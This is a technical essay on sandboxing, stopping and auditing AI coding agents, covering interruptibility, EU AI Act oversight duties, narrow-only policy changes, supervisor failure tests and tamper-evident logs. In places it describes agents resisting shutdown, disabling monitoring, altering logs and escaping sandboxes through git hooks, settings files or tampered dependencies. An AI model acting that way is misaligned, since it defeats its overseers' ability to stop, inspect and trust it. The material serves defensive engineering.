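When a person interrupts the agent, the person chooses its next action. Sarsa includes that action in its estimate, so interruptions affect the values it learns. Q-learning uses the best available action instead, regardless of what the agent actually did next. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the learner still tries every action often enough, so the person can't interrupt at every step from the start. They also show that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

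This result covers what a learner picks up from repeated interruptions. It assumes that the person's stop works, and it gives no guarantee for a language model that reads a message saying someone is about to switch it off. Later experiments, including some that Palisade Research published in 2025, found that language models sometimes resist a shutdown to finish a task. It is unclear how often an ordinary coding agent would do this, but the rate doesn't matter for a supervisor that can stop the agent without its help.

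For an agent in a cgroup, such a stop could go as follows. The supervisor first refuses all new requests and closes the agent's connections, which it can do from outside the sandbox. It may then give the harness five seconds to save its work. After that, the supervisor freezes the group whether or not the harness has replied. If the kernel doesn't report the group as frozen, the supervisor kills the whole group by writing "1" to `cgroup.kill`. This also works on frozen processes, because the kernel can kill them without letting them run first.

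Freezing the agent's programs before killing them could also let an investigator examine them after a suspicious event. Gushchin notes that a debugging program can attach to a frozen process and read its state.

If the agent may have taken over the kernel inside a VM, the supervisor can't rely on a freeze inside that VM and has to halt the VM from the host. A successful Firecracker pause call guarantees that the VM has stopped. Before suspending a VM, AWS's service calls a "suspend hook" inside it so that programs can save their data. An operator who plans to rely on that service in an emergency should test what happens when the hook never replies.

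### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, these overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A coding agent that repairs a test wouldn't normally fall into it, but a company might put the same supervisor around an agent that sorts job applications. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment,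 and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products, such as lifts, that already have their own EU safety rules.

Article 14 doesn't prescribe a mechanism, so a freeze, a suspended VM or a kill could each qualify. Reaching a safe state is harder, because a frozen agent may have left a record half-updated or a remote job running. A provider who offers only a freeze would have to show that stopping this way is safe for the task. A log of unfinished steps and a list of remote jobs to cancel would strengthen the provider's case, and the supervisor already needs both for an ordinary resume.

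## What the agent may change about its own confinement

By the middle of a task, an agent often knows things the operator didn't know when writing the policy. The coding agent may have finished with the network, for example, or found that the project keeps needing a package the policy leaves out. The supervisor can use this information, but the agent may also be following a planted instruction, so the builder has to decide which changes can take effect just because the agent requests them.

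| What the agent wants to do | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the limits on it | Yes, with secrets removed | It can plan within the limits instead of finding them by failing |
| Ask for an exception | Yes | Asking changes nothing until the supervisor acts |
| Narrow its own limits | Yes, if logging and the control channel still work | The operator has already accepted everything the agent can still do |
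| Propose a lasting change | With approval before it takes effect | Repeated exceptions can reveal a fault in the policy, but a lasting change also affects tasks that nobody has looked at yet |
| Widen its own limits | No | A hijacked agent could remove every limit |
| Edit the policy files in use | No | The supervisor can't check a direct edit before it takes effect |
| Switch off or alter its log | No | Nobody could reconstruct what a hijacked agent had done |

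How often the agent must ask for approval is separate from what it can reach. In Brightwave's product, users can choose a "full access" mode that removes approval prompts, but the agent's commands stay confined and have no network access. Codex has a setting that turns off prompts in any sandbox mode, and another flag that turns off both the prompts and the sandbox. A builder should leave out a flag that does both, because people who are only tired of prompts will use it.

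### Why the agent may narrow but never widen

An agent may narrow its own limits but not widen them, and this rule works without anyone having to judge the agent's motives. The perimeter would protect nothing if a hijacked agent could widen its limits. A hijacked agent that narrows them can normally do no worse than make its own task fail, which it could also do by stopping work.

An honest agent can also use narrowing to protect itself. Suppose the coding agent has installed its package and next has to read a stranger's bug report. It gives up network access first. If the report contains an instruction to upload the project's files, the agent may try to obey, but the upload will fail. This works only if the agent can't restore its own access, so returning to the operator's original policy counts as widening and needs a request.

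Let A(P) be the set of operations that policy P allows. A change from P to Q narrows the policy if A(Q) ⊆ A(P), meaning that Q allows nothing that P didn't. Checking this by comparing two files is error-prone, because an added line can widen a policy. In Claude Code's settings, for example, an `allowRead` entry reopens a path inside a folder that `denyRead` blocks. In Commey's ZTAC, the first matching rule wins, so moving a line can change what the policy allows.

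A supervisor can avoid the comparison by keeping the agent's restrictions in a list, R, separate from P, and allowing only the operations that both lists allow. Nothing the agent writes in R can then permit an operation that P doesn't allow. If one list would allow an operation and the other would hold it for a person, the supervisor holds it. Landlock combines its sets of rules in a similar way.

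Narrowing an agent's limits can still cause problems if it takes effect partway through a database update or similar operation, so the supervisor should apply the change between operations. An agent might also narrow its limits until it can't work, then ask for more access than it started with. The approval prompt should show the operator's original limit next to the request so that the reviewer notices the increase.

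A more serious objection is that widening the agent's limits is sometimes the right decision when nobody is awake to approve it. The operator can write rules in advance for predictable cases, but in other cases the agent has to wait. Waiting does little harm if the agent is fixing a failing test, but it could do serious harm if the agent keeps a company's servers running. The operator should give that kind of agent broader limits from the start rather than let it set its own.

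### When narrowing blocks the log

A change can satisfy the subset rule and still make the system less safe. Codex, for example, can send records of prompts, approvals and tool results to a log collector. If a harness inside a sandbox sent its records this way and the agent gave up all network access, the collector would stop receiving them. Similarly, if a scanner that checks for passwords before each commit ran under the agent's restrictions, the agent could hide a file from it by giving up its own permission to read that file.

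The narrowing rule therefore needs a lower bound. Let F be the operations that oversight requires from inside the sandbox, such as sending log records and using the control channel. The supervisor accepts a new policy Q only if F ⊆ A(Q) ⊆ A(P). Ideally, the log and the scanner run outside the sandbox, where the agent's restrictions don't apply, so that F stays small. The restrictions should cover only the agent that asked for them and the processes it starts, or one agent could disable another.

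Logging can also fail for other reasons, such as a full disk. Brightwave's supervisor records each intended change before making it, and refuses the change if it can't store the record. An agent that filled the disk could stall its own work, but it still couldn't change anything without a record.

### When the policy contains secrets

A policy file may contain a password in a proxy's address or the name of an unannounced project. If the agent reads the file, the harness sends its contents to the model's provider along with the rest of the conversation.

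The supervisor can instead generate a summary for the agent that lists its folders, its permitted sites and the operations that need approval. Passwords should be in a separate store, and the policy should contain only a label for each one. If a name is confidential, the supervisor can leave it out of the summary and answer the agent's questions about one operation at a time. The agent could still find some rules by guessing, so this reduces casual exposure but doesn't keep the policy secret from an attacker.

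### When the agent maintains the policy's repository

Many teams keep policies in a repository so that people can review each change. Eventually, someone will ask an agent to edit those policies, perhaps to remove outdated sites from a list. The agent can do this safely if it works on a separate branch while the supervisor enforces an installed copy that the agent can't write to. The edit is then only a proposal. GitLab's agent platform takes a similar approach by loading a project's settings only from the default branch.

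The agent's account must not be able to approve or merge a proposed policy change, or to change who may approve it. Scripts that install the policy need the same protection as the policy itself. An approved change should take effect in the next session, so that an agent hijacked in the current session can't use it straight away.

A reviewer may not see the effect of a policy change from its text. For example, deleting one line from a list of blocked sites can look like routine cleanup. The supervisor can run the old and new policies against a month of logged requests and show every decision that differs. If 40 requests that used to wait for a person's approval would now go straight through, the reviewer should know that before approving the change. The log contains only what agents have already tried, so the supervisor should also list every site and folder that the new policy would make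 accessible for the first time.

### Tightening limits when untrusted code starts

Installing packages takes network access and permission to write in the folder that holds them, but the tests that follow should keep neither. To remove such access at the right moment, Wang and Zheng's Sandlock lets the program that starts the sandbox supply a callback, a function that runs when the agent's code makes certain system calls. A version for the coding agent, adapted from the paper's example, could look like this:

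```python
def on_event(event, ctx):
    if event.syscall == "execve" and event.argv_contains("pytest"):
        ctx.restrict_network([])
        ctx.deny_path("/home/ana/.cache/packages")
    return 0
```

The `execve` call starts a new program. When the agent uses it to start pytest, a common test runner, the kernel holds the call while the function empties the list of permitted network destinations and blocks the package cache. The function then returns 0, which lets the call proceed. The tests therefore start under the tighter limits, which last for the rest of the run.

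The callback can also refuse a call, or allow it and flag it for later attention. Wang and Zheng describe ways for it to tighten the policy but none to loosen it. The callback belongs to the program outside the sandbox, so the agent can't rewrite it. A supervisor could offer the same two operations to the agent as narrowing requests.

The trigger is the weak part, because hostile code can run under another name. If the callback never recognised the test runner, the network would stay open. It is safer to give the installer network access for a short, fixed time and use the callback to end it early. If the callback misses the test runner, the network then stays open for a few more minutes instead of the whole session.

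Sandlock can also avoid changing limits mid-run by splitting a task into stages, each in its own sandbox, and passing one stage's output to the next. The first stage might read untrusted text without network access, and the second might use the network without seeing that text. The sandboxes don't check what a stage passes on, so a hijacked first stage can still send misleading output to the second.

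### Indirect ways to change the policy

Blocking direct edits to the policy isn't enough, because programs outside the sandbox read files that the agent can write. Commey cites seven reported escapes by coding agents, most of which relied on such programs rather than on a flaw in the sandbox.

| Where the change happens | Why it matters | Countermeasure in use |
|---|---|---|
| Settings files in the workspace | The harness may load them at its next start | Codex makes its settings folder read-only, and may keep the whole session read-only until the user trusts the project |
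| Version-control hooks | Git runs these programs at events such as a commit, often outside the sandbox | Codex makes the `.git` folder read-only |
| Environment variables | Programs that start later may change their behaviour to match | Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to the user's shell start-up files, and ZTAC holds changes to `.envrc`, a file that can set variables for a project |
| Set-up scripts | They can run before any limits are in force | GitLab recommends that a security reviewer approve each change |
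| Options that run a command unsandboxed | The command gets all the user's rights | Administrators can rule out full access in Codex, and can make Claude Code ignore the model's requests to leave the sandbox |
| Files that an editor or build tool runs later | They run with the user's rights, perhaps days afterwards | ZTAC holds many such changes for approval |

The supervisor should keep its own list of environment variables and set each process's environment from that list, instead of copying whatever the last command left. Codex also has an optional setting that stops commands from using a login shell, which would read the user's start-up files.

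On GitLab's platform, a project's set-up script runs outside the sandbox and can see the access tokens of the user who started the job. Anyone who can change the script can therefore affect what runs in other people's sessions. Even if an administrator requires the sandbox, GitLab can't guarantee complete isolation for a project that has its own set-up script or system image, because the project supplies its own copy of the sandbox program. An agent should never be able to change the script or the image without review.

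Rules written for convenience can also let commands run outside the sandbox. OpenAI lets its staff's agents run some common commands there without approval, including `kubectl get`, which inspects a cluster of servers. The rule matches only the first words of the command, so it also allows `kubectl get` commands that print stored passwords, if the user's account may read them. For a few common queries, the supervisor could run the command itself and return only the output the agent needs.

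### Read-only `.git` and `.codex`

OpenAI explains that Codex keeps `.git` and `.codex`, including everything inside them, read-only to prevent direct changes to Git's hooks and Codex's project settings. If `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too, according to OpenAI's documentation. On Windows, the first version of the sandbox protected Git's folders with access control lists, which record who may do what to each file (InfoQ, 2026).

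Git stores commits in `.git`, so the agent can't commit its work without an exception. For a linked worktree, which is an extra working copy of a repository, Claude Code's sandbox allows writes to the shared `.git` folder so that commits work, but still blocks writes to the hooks and the configuration file. This is more convenient, but Anthropic has to identify every dangerous file in the folder. Codex's broader rule is safer for an agent that only edits code, because the programmer can commit the changes after reading them.

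A protected folder might not exist when the session starts. If the supervisor protected only existing folders, the agent could create the missing one and put settings in it. Codex's Linux sandbox also blocks missing paths to prevent this, and a builder should test this case on every platform.

OpenAI's sample settings for its staff make a whole development folder writable, so an agent working on one project may be able to change the others. The documentation describes protection for a `.git` folder directly inside each writable folder. An operator who makes a parent folder writable should check that the `.git` folders further down are also read-only, or list each project as its own writable folder.

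### A dependency that runs when someone saves a file

A project folder usually contains other people's programs as well as its own code. OpenAI's example is Prettier, which formats code. JavaScript projects keep copies of such tools in a folder called `node_modules`. If an agent put malicious code into the project's copy of Prettier, and the programmer's editor ran Prettier on every save, saving a file could run the malicious code outside the sandbox. Git often ignores `node_modules`, so the change might not appear in its list of modified files.

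Neither a person nor Codex's automated reviewer would get a request to approve this write, because it stays inside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on the model's training as a second layer, but training sets no hard limit.

ZTAC requires approval for changes to shell scripts, editor settings and the files that control automated builds. Some tools recognise a folder by its contents rather than its name, so ZTAC's rules cover the file that makes a folder runnable, such as the one that marks a separate Python environment. ZTAC applies the same rules to the programs it starts for the agent, so a script can't make a change that the agent couldn't make directly. But the rules Commey describes don't mention ordinary installed packages such as Prettier.

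The supervisor can let only the installer write to the package folder and make it read-only for everything else. If the agent has to change the folder, the supervisor can delete it afterwards and reinstall the packages, checking each file's hash. With Sandlock, a reviewer could also look through a command's captured file changes before applying them, including those that Git ignores, but this is impractical when thousands of package files have changed.

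No list of protected files can be complete, because the programmer will eventually run the agent's ordinary code too. The list is for files that run without anyone deciding to run them. Someone has to review the rest of the code before running it outside a sandbox, or keep the editor and build tools inside one.

### Settings that users and projects cannot loosen

A user, a project or an agent might loosen an organisation's limits in a local file. Codex separates preferences, stored in `config.toml`, from requirements, which administrators set and users can't override. OpenAI's own requirements limit sites and sandbox modes, and restrict web searches to a stored copy of the results. Administrators can deliver requirements from the cloud, through macOS device management or in a local file, and can test different versions on different teams. A local requirements file is useful only if the agent's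 account can't write to it. Administrators can also set instructions for Codex's automated reviewer that override a user's own.

Claude Code's managed settings work differently for single values and for lists. According to Anthropic, if an administrator sets an on/off option, such as whether the sandbox is on, Claude Code ignores the developer's value. But because it merges lists, a developer can add entries that widen them. Suppose the organisation permits `packages.example` and `docs.example`, and a project's settings permit `docs.example` and `files.example`:

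| How the supervisor combines the lists | Sites the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| Merges them | `packages.example`, `docs.example`, `files.example` |
| Keeps only sites on both lists | `docs.example` |
| Uses only the organisation's list | `packages.example`, `docs.example` |

The supervisor should allow only the sites that are on both the organisation's list and the project's. This follows the narrow-only rule, because a project can then remove sites but never add one. The supervisor should merge lists of blocked sites instead. The organisation's list of allowed sites has to cover every project, which could give each project more access than it needs. An organisation can avoid that by setting a long list as the maximum and a short one as the default.

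The third method is available in Claude Code through two settings. `allowManagedDomainsOnly` makes Claude Code use only the administrator's list of permitted sites, and `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` does the same for the `allowRead` list. Both are off unless an administrator turns them on.

There is no such setting for `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so a developer can always add to it. If a company needs a limit that its developers can't remove, it should run all of Claude Code inside a container or VM that they don't control. An excluded command would then run outside the inner sandbox but still inside the container or VM.

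## Testing the perimeter and recording what crossed it

The operator sets limits in a policy, but whether they are in force on a particular machine also depends on its kernel, its installed packages and the settings that other people have merged, so a reviewer has to test them there. The reviewer tries a few forbidden but harmless operations from inside the sandbox, then breaks the supervisor on purpose and tries them again.

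### Harmless probes

A probe is a short script that attempts one operation inside the sandbox and reports what happened. For the coding agent's sandbox, a reviewer could start with four:

| Attempt that should fail | Matching attempt that should succeed | Evidence from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Create a file in the programmer's home folder | Create a file in the repository | The home folder has no new file |
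| Read a decoy key in a blocked folder | Read the same decoy from outside the sandbox | The decoy's text appears nowhere in the agent's output |
| Connect to an unlisted test server that the reviewer runs | Connect to that server from outside the sandbox | The server's log shows only the outside connection |
| Connect to a dummy local service through a Unix socket | Connect to that service from outside the sandbox | The service's log shows only the outside connection |

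The matching attempts are necessary because an operation can fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. An ordinary user can't write to system folders anyway, a read fails if the file doesn't exist, and a connection fails if the server is down. In ZTAC's attack tests, Commey ran every attack against a setup with no defences to confirm that it worked. Each secret was a unique string, so finding it in a server's log proved a leak. If a test server failed to start, the harness marked the trial invalid instead of counting the attack as blocked.

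The reviewer should run each probe by every route the agent has, including a shell command, a program that the command starts, and the harness's built-in file tools, which follow separate rules in Claude Code. If the supervisor and the sandbox enforce the same policy, the reviewer should also compare them. Commey wrote down the expected results for 52 combinations of path and access, then tested each one through both the supervisor and the sandbox. All the results matched the expected ones, including 3 cases where the two differ by design.

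Probes should also cover ordinary work, because faults that disrupt it give users a reason to switch the sandbox off. One of ZTAC's safety settings broke Git's normal display of changed lines, and Commey's tests missed this at first because they only had Git produce a summary of the changes.

### GitLab's Sandbox Probe

GitLab's agent platform runs each agent in a job called a flow, on a machine called a runner that carries out a project's automated work. The platform sandboxes flows with Anthropic's sandbox runtime. A flow can write in its working folder and the temporary folder, can't read the folder of SSH keys, and can connect only to permitted sites. Four destinations are always permitted, including the customer's own GitLab server.

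According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the sandbox works only if the job's system image includes the runtime, the session runs on a runner, and the job can create the namespaces that the runtime needs. If the runtime is missing or can't create the sandbox, the flow runs without it by default and can still run fine. The lists of permitted sites then have no effect, the flow can connect to anything its runner can, and the job log contains a warning.

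GitLab 19.6 added a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail rather than run unsandboxed. The owner of a top-level group can turn it on for every project in the group, and projects can't override it. The setting still can't guarantee isolation for projects with their own image or set-up script. GitLab suggests limiting unsandboxed jobs with a firewall on the runner's host, which would also help with those projects because their images can't replace it.

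The site rules are also easy to misread. The group's owner sets lists of allowed and blocked sites, and a project can add its own lists in `agent-config.yml`. GitLab adds the project's allowed sites to the group's in flexible mode but ignores them in strict mode. It combines the two lists of blocked sites in both modes.

GitLab published Sandbox Probe, a flow that lets customers check the outcome. The agent runs two fixed scripts and posts their output as comments in the project's issue tracker. It doesn't choose the checks or interpret the results, which leaves less room for a model's mistakes to affect the report. The main script makes 14 checks. It compares the settings in force with the expected ones, tries to write to permitted and protected paths, and tries to reach each of five sites in three ways.

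The report's top line is either ACTIVE or NOT ACTIVE. ACTIVE means that the sandbox's settings exist and that an attempt to write outside the permitted paths failed. GitLab's default image runs everything as root, the administrator's account, so ordinary file permissions can't explain the failure.

GitLab ran the probe in both modes on 16 October 2026, and all 14 results matched the expected ones each time. The sites gave these results:

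| Site | Rule that covers it | Flexible mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gitlab.com` | Always open | Allowed | Allowed |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | GitLab's recommended list | Allowed | Allowed |
| `example.com` | The project's allowed list | Allowed | Blocked |
| `pypi.org` | The recommended list and the project's blocked list | Blocked | Blocked |
| `httpbin.org` | None | Blocked | Blocked |

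A revised probe also matched on all 14 checks in flexible mode on 17 November. The result for `pypi.org` confirms that a blocked entry overrides an allowed one. The proxy returns the same message, `blocked-by-allowlist`, for every refusal, so a reviewer has to look at the settings checks to find out which rule applied.

GitLab lists several gaps in the probe. The probe can't test the rule on SSH keys because the default image has no SSH folder, though a reviewer could add a decoy folder to a test image. It also doesn't test traffic to the local machine and to private network addresses, which bypasses the proxy. A company with internal services at those addresses needs further probes. The flow's GitLab tokens also remain readable inside the sandbox because the flow needs them.

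Five sites are also a small sample. The probe's project enables GitLab's recommended list, which allows access to more than 100 addresses, including cloud storage services where an agent could upload data. A reviewer can replace the five sites with others and state whether each should be allowed.

The platform loads a project's settings only from the default branch (the project's main line of code), so GitLab advises customers to protect that branch. A reviewer who edits the list of sites on a separate branch and then runs the probe is therefore still testing the old list.

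Central settings can also take time to arrive. Clients of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, fetch an organisation's settings when the user signs in and refresh them every hour, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026). A probe that runs ten minutes after a change may therefore test the previous settings. In a preview announced by GitHub (2026), administrators can set sandbox limits for Copilot in JetBrains code editors. These limits override the user's settings, and Copilot locks the affected controls. A locked control shows that the policy has arrived, but the reviewer still needs a probe to check that the operating system enforces it.

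### Breaking the supervisor on purpose

A perimeter that passes every probe can still fail open if the supervisor crashes mid-run. The reviewer should cause each of these failures on a test machine:

| What the reviewer does | Safe result | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Kills the supervisor while the perimeter is up | The agent's processes end, and forbidden operations fail until they do | The kernel ends the sandbox with its parent and keeps its rules on every process |
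| Kills it during a lease | The agent loses the connection that the lease allowed | The relay is part of the supervisor, so the kernel closes its connections |
| Kills it while a request is pending | The agent gets no permission | The socket closes, and the harness treats this as a refusal |
| Hangs it | Requests time out as refusals, and the sandbox ends | The harness has a time limit, and a separate watchdog kills the sandbox |
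| Floods it with requests | It refuses the excess, and the operator can still pause the agent | Size and rate limits apply, and the operator has a separate channel |
| Restarts it | The perimeter is up, with no leases, and old requests fail | The supervisor reloads its protected policy and reads its replay log from disk |

A Linux process can be configured so that the kernel kills it when its parent exits. Its children don't inherit this setting, so if the supervisor relied on it alone, the test suite's 40 processes could outlive the agent. A process ID (PID) namespace is more thorough, because the kernel kills everything in the namespace when its first process ends. Bubblewrap's `--die-with-parent` option kills the sandbox's processes when the program that started Bubblewrap dies. macOS has no direct equivalent, but a small helper outside the sandbox can watch the supervisor and kill the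 agent if the supervisor exits.

If the agent's processes are killed as soon as the supervisor dies, the reviewer learns nothing about the kernel rules. To test them, the reviewer can switch off the automatic kill in a test build, kill the supervisor, and run the probes again. The Landlock rules and seccomp filter should still apply, and any system call that needs the supervisor should fail. A new supervisor normally can't take over the old filter's connection to the kernel, so it has to start a fresh sandbox.

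During a lease, the reviewer should start a slow download from a test server and then kill the supervisor. If the relay is a separate process, it may keep copying data with nothing left to end the lease. A lease that consists of a firewall rule can also outlast the supervisor. Linux's nftables firewall can set an expiry time on each permitted address, so the kernel removes the address even if the supervisor is dead. Removing it doesn't necessarily cut an existing connection, so the sandbox still has to end.

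A pending request needs several tests because the result depends on when the supervisor dies. The reviewer can kill the supervisor before the approval, after the approval, after it writes "started" in its log, and after the operation finishes but before it replies. In the first two cases, the operation shouldn't happen. In the other two, it may have happened, so the restarted supervisor should follow the same procedure as after a pause and check whether the operation happened before repeating it.

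The reviewer can test protection against replay by sending a signed request, restarting the supervisor and sending the identical bytes again, which the supervisor should refuse. In ZTAC, this test doesn't reach the replay log, because ZTAC refuses any request signed before the supervisor started. To reach the log, the request needs a timestamp slightly in the future, within ZTAC's one-second tolerance, and the restart has to finish before that time.

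A hung supervisor is harder to detect than a dead one because its sockets stay open. The kernel can hold a system call for it indefinitely, and a timer inside the hung supervisor can't end a lease. The remedy is a separate watchdog. The supervisor might signal it every second, and the watchdog would kill the agent's cgroup after five missed signals. The signal should come from the code that decides requests, because a supervisor stuck on a request would still look healthy if an independent timer sent the signal. In ZTAC, one stuck request would probably block all the others. To simulate a hang, the reviewer can stop the supervisor with SIGSTOP and time how long the agent keeps running.

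For the flood test, the reviewer can send 10,000 requests, including oversized and unfinished ones, and then order a pause through the operator's channel. The pause should take effect within its normal time limit. The reviewer should also check disk usage, because 10,000 refusals can fill a log. To keep the log small, the supervisor can combine repeated refusals into one entry with a count.

On a restart, the supervisor should first kill any agent processes left from the previous run. It should also check its own records. ZTAC's supervisor verifies its audit log and does not append to a damaged one. The reviewer can test this by changing one character in a copy of the log. Operators need a procedure for keeping the damaged log as evidence and starting a new one, or someone in a hurry may delete it.

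### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the reviewer kills the supervisor at a random moment in each of 300 separate runs, and the perimeter holds every time. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

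If the failure rate were higher than that, more than 95% of such tests would have found at least one failure. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer unless that number is very small.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company whose supervisors crash 1,000 times a year could therefore pass the 300-run test and still have as many as 10 unsafe crashes. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. After fixing the fault, the reviewer should restart the count, because the earlier runs tested different software.

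One of Commey's tests involved a race between a check and a file read. Its result could vary with timing, so Commey ran it 10 times with each set of defences. The attack succeeded every time with both relevant defences removed, which shows that the test could detect a failure. It never succeeded with either defence in place, but 10 clean trials still allow a failure rate of up to 26% for each combination, so this test needs many more repetitions.

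The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Trying to write to the same forbidden file 300 times on one laptop is close to a single trial, because the same rule produces the same result each time. Repetition is useful when the result depends on timing. The reviewer should vary the moment of the crash, the load on the machine and what the agent is doing, and test every kernel version the company uses.

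These numbers are of little use for an agent that searches for gaps. They apply if future events resemble the test runs, as crashes roughly do. Suppose 1 in 10,000 possible requests exposes a flaw. A test of 300 random requests would miss it 97% of the time. An agent that learns from each refusal might find the flaw much sooner than random testing would. It could then exploit the flaw with every request, raising the failure rate from 0.01% to 100% without any change in the software.

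ZTAC's existing attack tests had missed all eight flaws. Reviewers should therefore report deliberate attacks separately from crashes. For attacks, they should state who the testers were, how long they tried, what they knew and what they found, without turning the result into a percentage. The testers should have the source code and the policy, and should work on an isolated machine with decoy credentials.

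### What the record should contain

Even a well-tested perimeter lets some operations through, and investigators need to know which ones. For the package download, the supervisor's log might contain these entries:

| No. | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 14:32:07 | Agent `7c1e90…` requests `datetools` 2.4.1 from `packages.example`; held under rule 12 |
| 42 | 14:36:00 | Reviewer approves; approval ends at 14:46:00 |
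| 43 | 14:36:20 | Agent uses the approval; supervisor starts the download |
| 44 | 14:36:33 | Download complete; 12 MB received, 3 KB sent, file hash correct |

ZTAC's entries are similar. Each has a sequence number, identifies the agent and the request, and includes a hash of the request's parameters. It also gives the decision and the reason for it, describes the resolved object, and records whether the operation ran and how long each stage took. ZTAC records refused and held requests too, so a reviewer can see when an agent repeatedly tests a limit.

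Airlock, by Abdollahi and colleagues, records four kinds of event: each policy that the system loads, each file decision, each connection that the agent opens, and each connection or name lookup that leaves the machine. Recording the last two separately lets an investigator compare what the agent requested with what the supervisor sent. The policy's hash identifies the rules in force at each decision, even if someone later changed the policy.

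Airlock records every time a program creates, renames or deletes a file. Reads and writes are too numerous to log one by one, so it combines them into one entry for each open file. For network traffic, it records destinations and times, so an investigator can tell that the agent contacted the registry at 14:36, but not necessarily what it sent.

The log should also contain the supervisor's own starts, stops, leases and pauses. A regular entry, perhaps once a minute, lets a reviewer tell whether the agent was idle or logging had stopped. The reviewer can check that the log has an entry for every forbidden operation the probes sent to the supervisor. Landlock's refusals don't pass through the supervisor, so the builder has to collect those from the kernel, if the kernel supports this.

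Abdollahi and colleagues note that audits after recent incidents found some agents had disabled monitoring and altered logs to hide what they had done. When Commey removed the sandbox around the agent, one of the scripted attacks truncated ZTAC's audit log. Only the supervisor should be able to write to the log, and an agent shouldn't be able to read a log that covers other agents' work.

Text from the agent remains untrustworthy after it is logged. If a reason the agent gives contains a line break, the text after the break could look like a second entry, so the supervisor should store each entry in a format that marks where the agent's text begins and ends. If a company uses a language model to search its logs, instructions in the agent's text could mislead that model.

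### ZTAC's signed hash chain

ZTAC uses a hash chain to reveal changes to its log. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the supervisor signs each one. If someone changes entry 42 from "refused" to "approved", its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 43. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle also breaks the chain.

The end of the log is harder to protect. If someone deletes the last entry, 44, entries 41 to 43 still form a valid chain. To detect this, an investigator needs a copy of entry 44's hash from somewhere else. ZTAC returns each entry's hash and signature to the agent as a receipt, but an agent that is hiding something won't hand over the receipt. The operator should therefore copy the latest hash to another machine every few minutes.

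The copy also protects against someone who takes over the supervisor. With the supervisor's signing key, an intruder could change an old entry and then recalculate and sign every later one. The new chain would pass ZTAC's own check, but it wouldn't match the hash on the other machine.

ZTAC writes a log entry before it carries out an allowed operation and another afterwards, and it refuses the operation if it can't write the first. If it can't write the second, it reports the failure but can't undo the operation.

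A written audit entry may not yet be safe on the disk, because operating systems usually keep new data in memory for a short time, where a power failure can erase it. ZTAC can force each audit entry to disk, but this option was off when Commey measured the median of 4.0 milliseconds per request. If each audit entry took about as long to write as the replay log does, two of them would raise the total to around 11 milliseconds, still negligible for occasional requests.

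### Airlock's external ledger

Airlock also chains its entries by hash, but it copies them to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries and never changes or removes old ones. Airlock groups its entries into short time windows. For each window, it sends the ledger the entries and a digest of them, then keeps the signed receipt the ledger returns.

If the agent later takes over the supervisor's VM, it can add false entries from then on, but it can't change the ones already in the ledger. If it deletes the local log, the ledger still has the entries that fit in each submission. For those that didn't fit, the ledger shows how many there were and which sandbox they came from.

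An investigator also has to know what software wrote the entries. The ledger accepts entries only from the holder of a particular key, but this doesn't show which program used the key. Each time it starts, Airlock puts a token from the processor at the beginning of its chain. The token identifies the key, that particular start-up and the software that the VM started with. If someone copied the token to the beginning of a forged chain, the chain's key or start-up would not match the token, which would expose the forgery.

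A new HTTPS connection, the encrypted kind that most websites use, opens only after the ledger has recorded it. The record comes first because a connection can't be undone, according to Abdollahi and colleagues. The wait averages 259 milliseconds, mostly because the ledger takes a median of 213 milliseconds to respond. A task in their tests opened 14.6 such connections on average, mainly to reach the model, so the waits added 3.8 seconds. With the ledger on, the average task took 95.0 seconds instead of 91.4, an increase of 4%.

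File operations don't wait for the ledger. Airlock queues a record for each one, which takes about a millionth of a second. One file-heavy run made 236,000 file requests, and recording them added 0.16 seconds. If the requests had each waited 213 milliseconds for the ledger, one after another, the run would have taken about 14 hours longer.

| | ZTAC | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the log | The supervisor's machine | The supervisor's VM and an external ledger |
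| Operations that wait for an entry | Every allowed operation waits for a local entry | New HTTPS connections wait for the ledger |
| What an intruder who controls the supervisor can do | Rewrite the whole log, unless someone has kept a later hash elsewhere | Add false entries, but not change those in the ledger |
| What a takeover or crash can cost | After a power failure, entries not yet on the disk | After a takeover, the last few seconds of file, plain web and name-lookup entries |

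Airlock's rule leaves a gap because unencrypted web requests and name lookups don't wait for the ledger, even though they can't be undone either. A name lookup can carry a few words of data in the name itself. A supervisor can close most of this gap by refusing unencrypted web requests and looking up only names that the policy permits.

### Which operations should wait

A supervisor can make an operation wait for its record to be stored, depending on how hard the operation is to undo. Edits inside the repository can go ahead while their records are queued, because the programmer can restore the old files. The supervisor should force a record to its own disk before opening a lease or handing over a file. An operation that sends data off the machine, such as an upload or a payment, should wait until another machine has stored the record.

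The coding agent made 6 control requests in its 40-minute session. Making each one wait 259 milliseconds for an external ledger would add 1.6 seconds in total, a delay nobody would notice.

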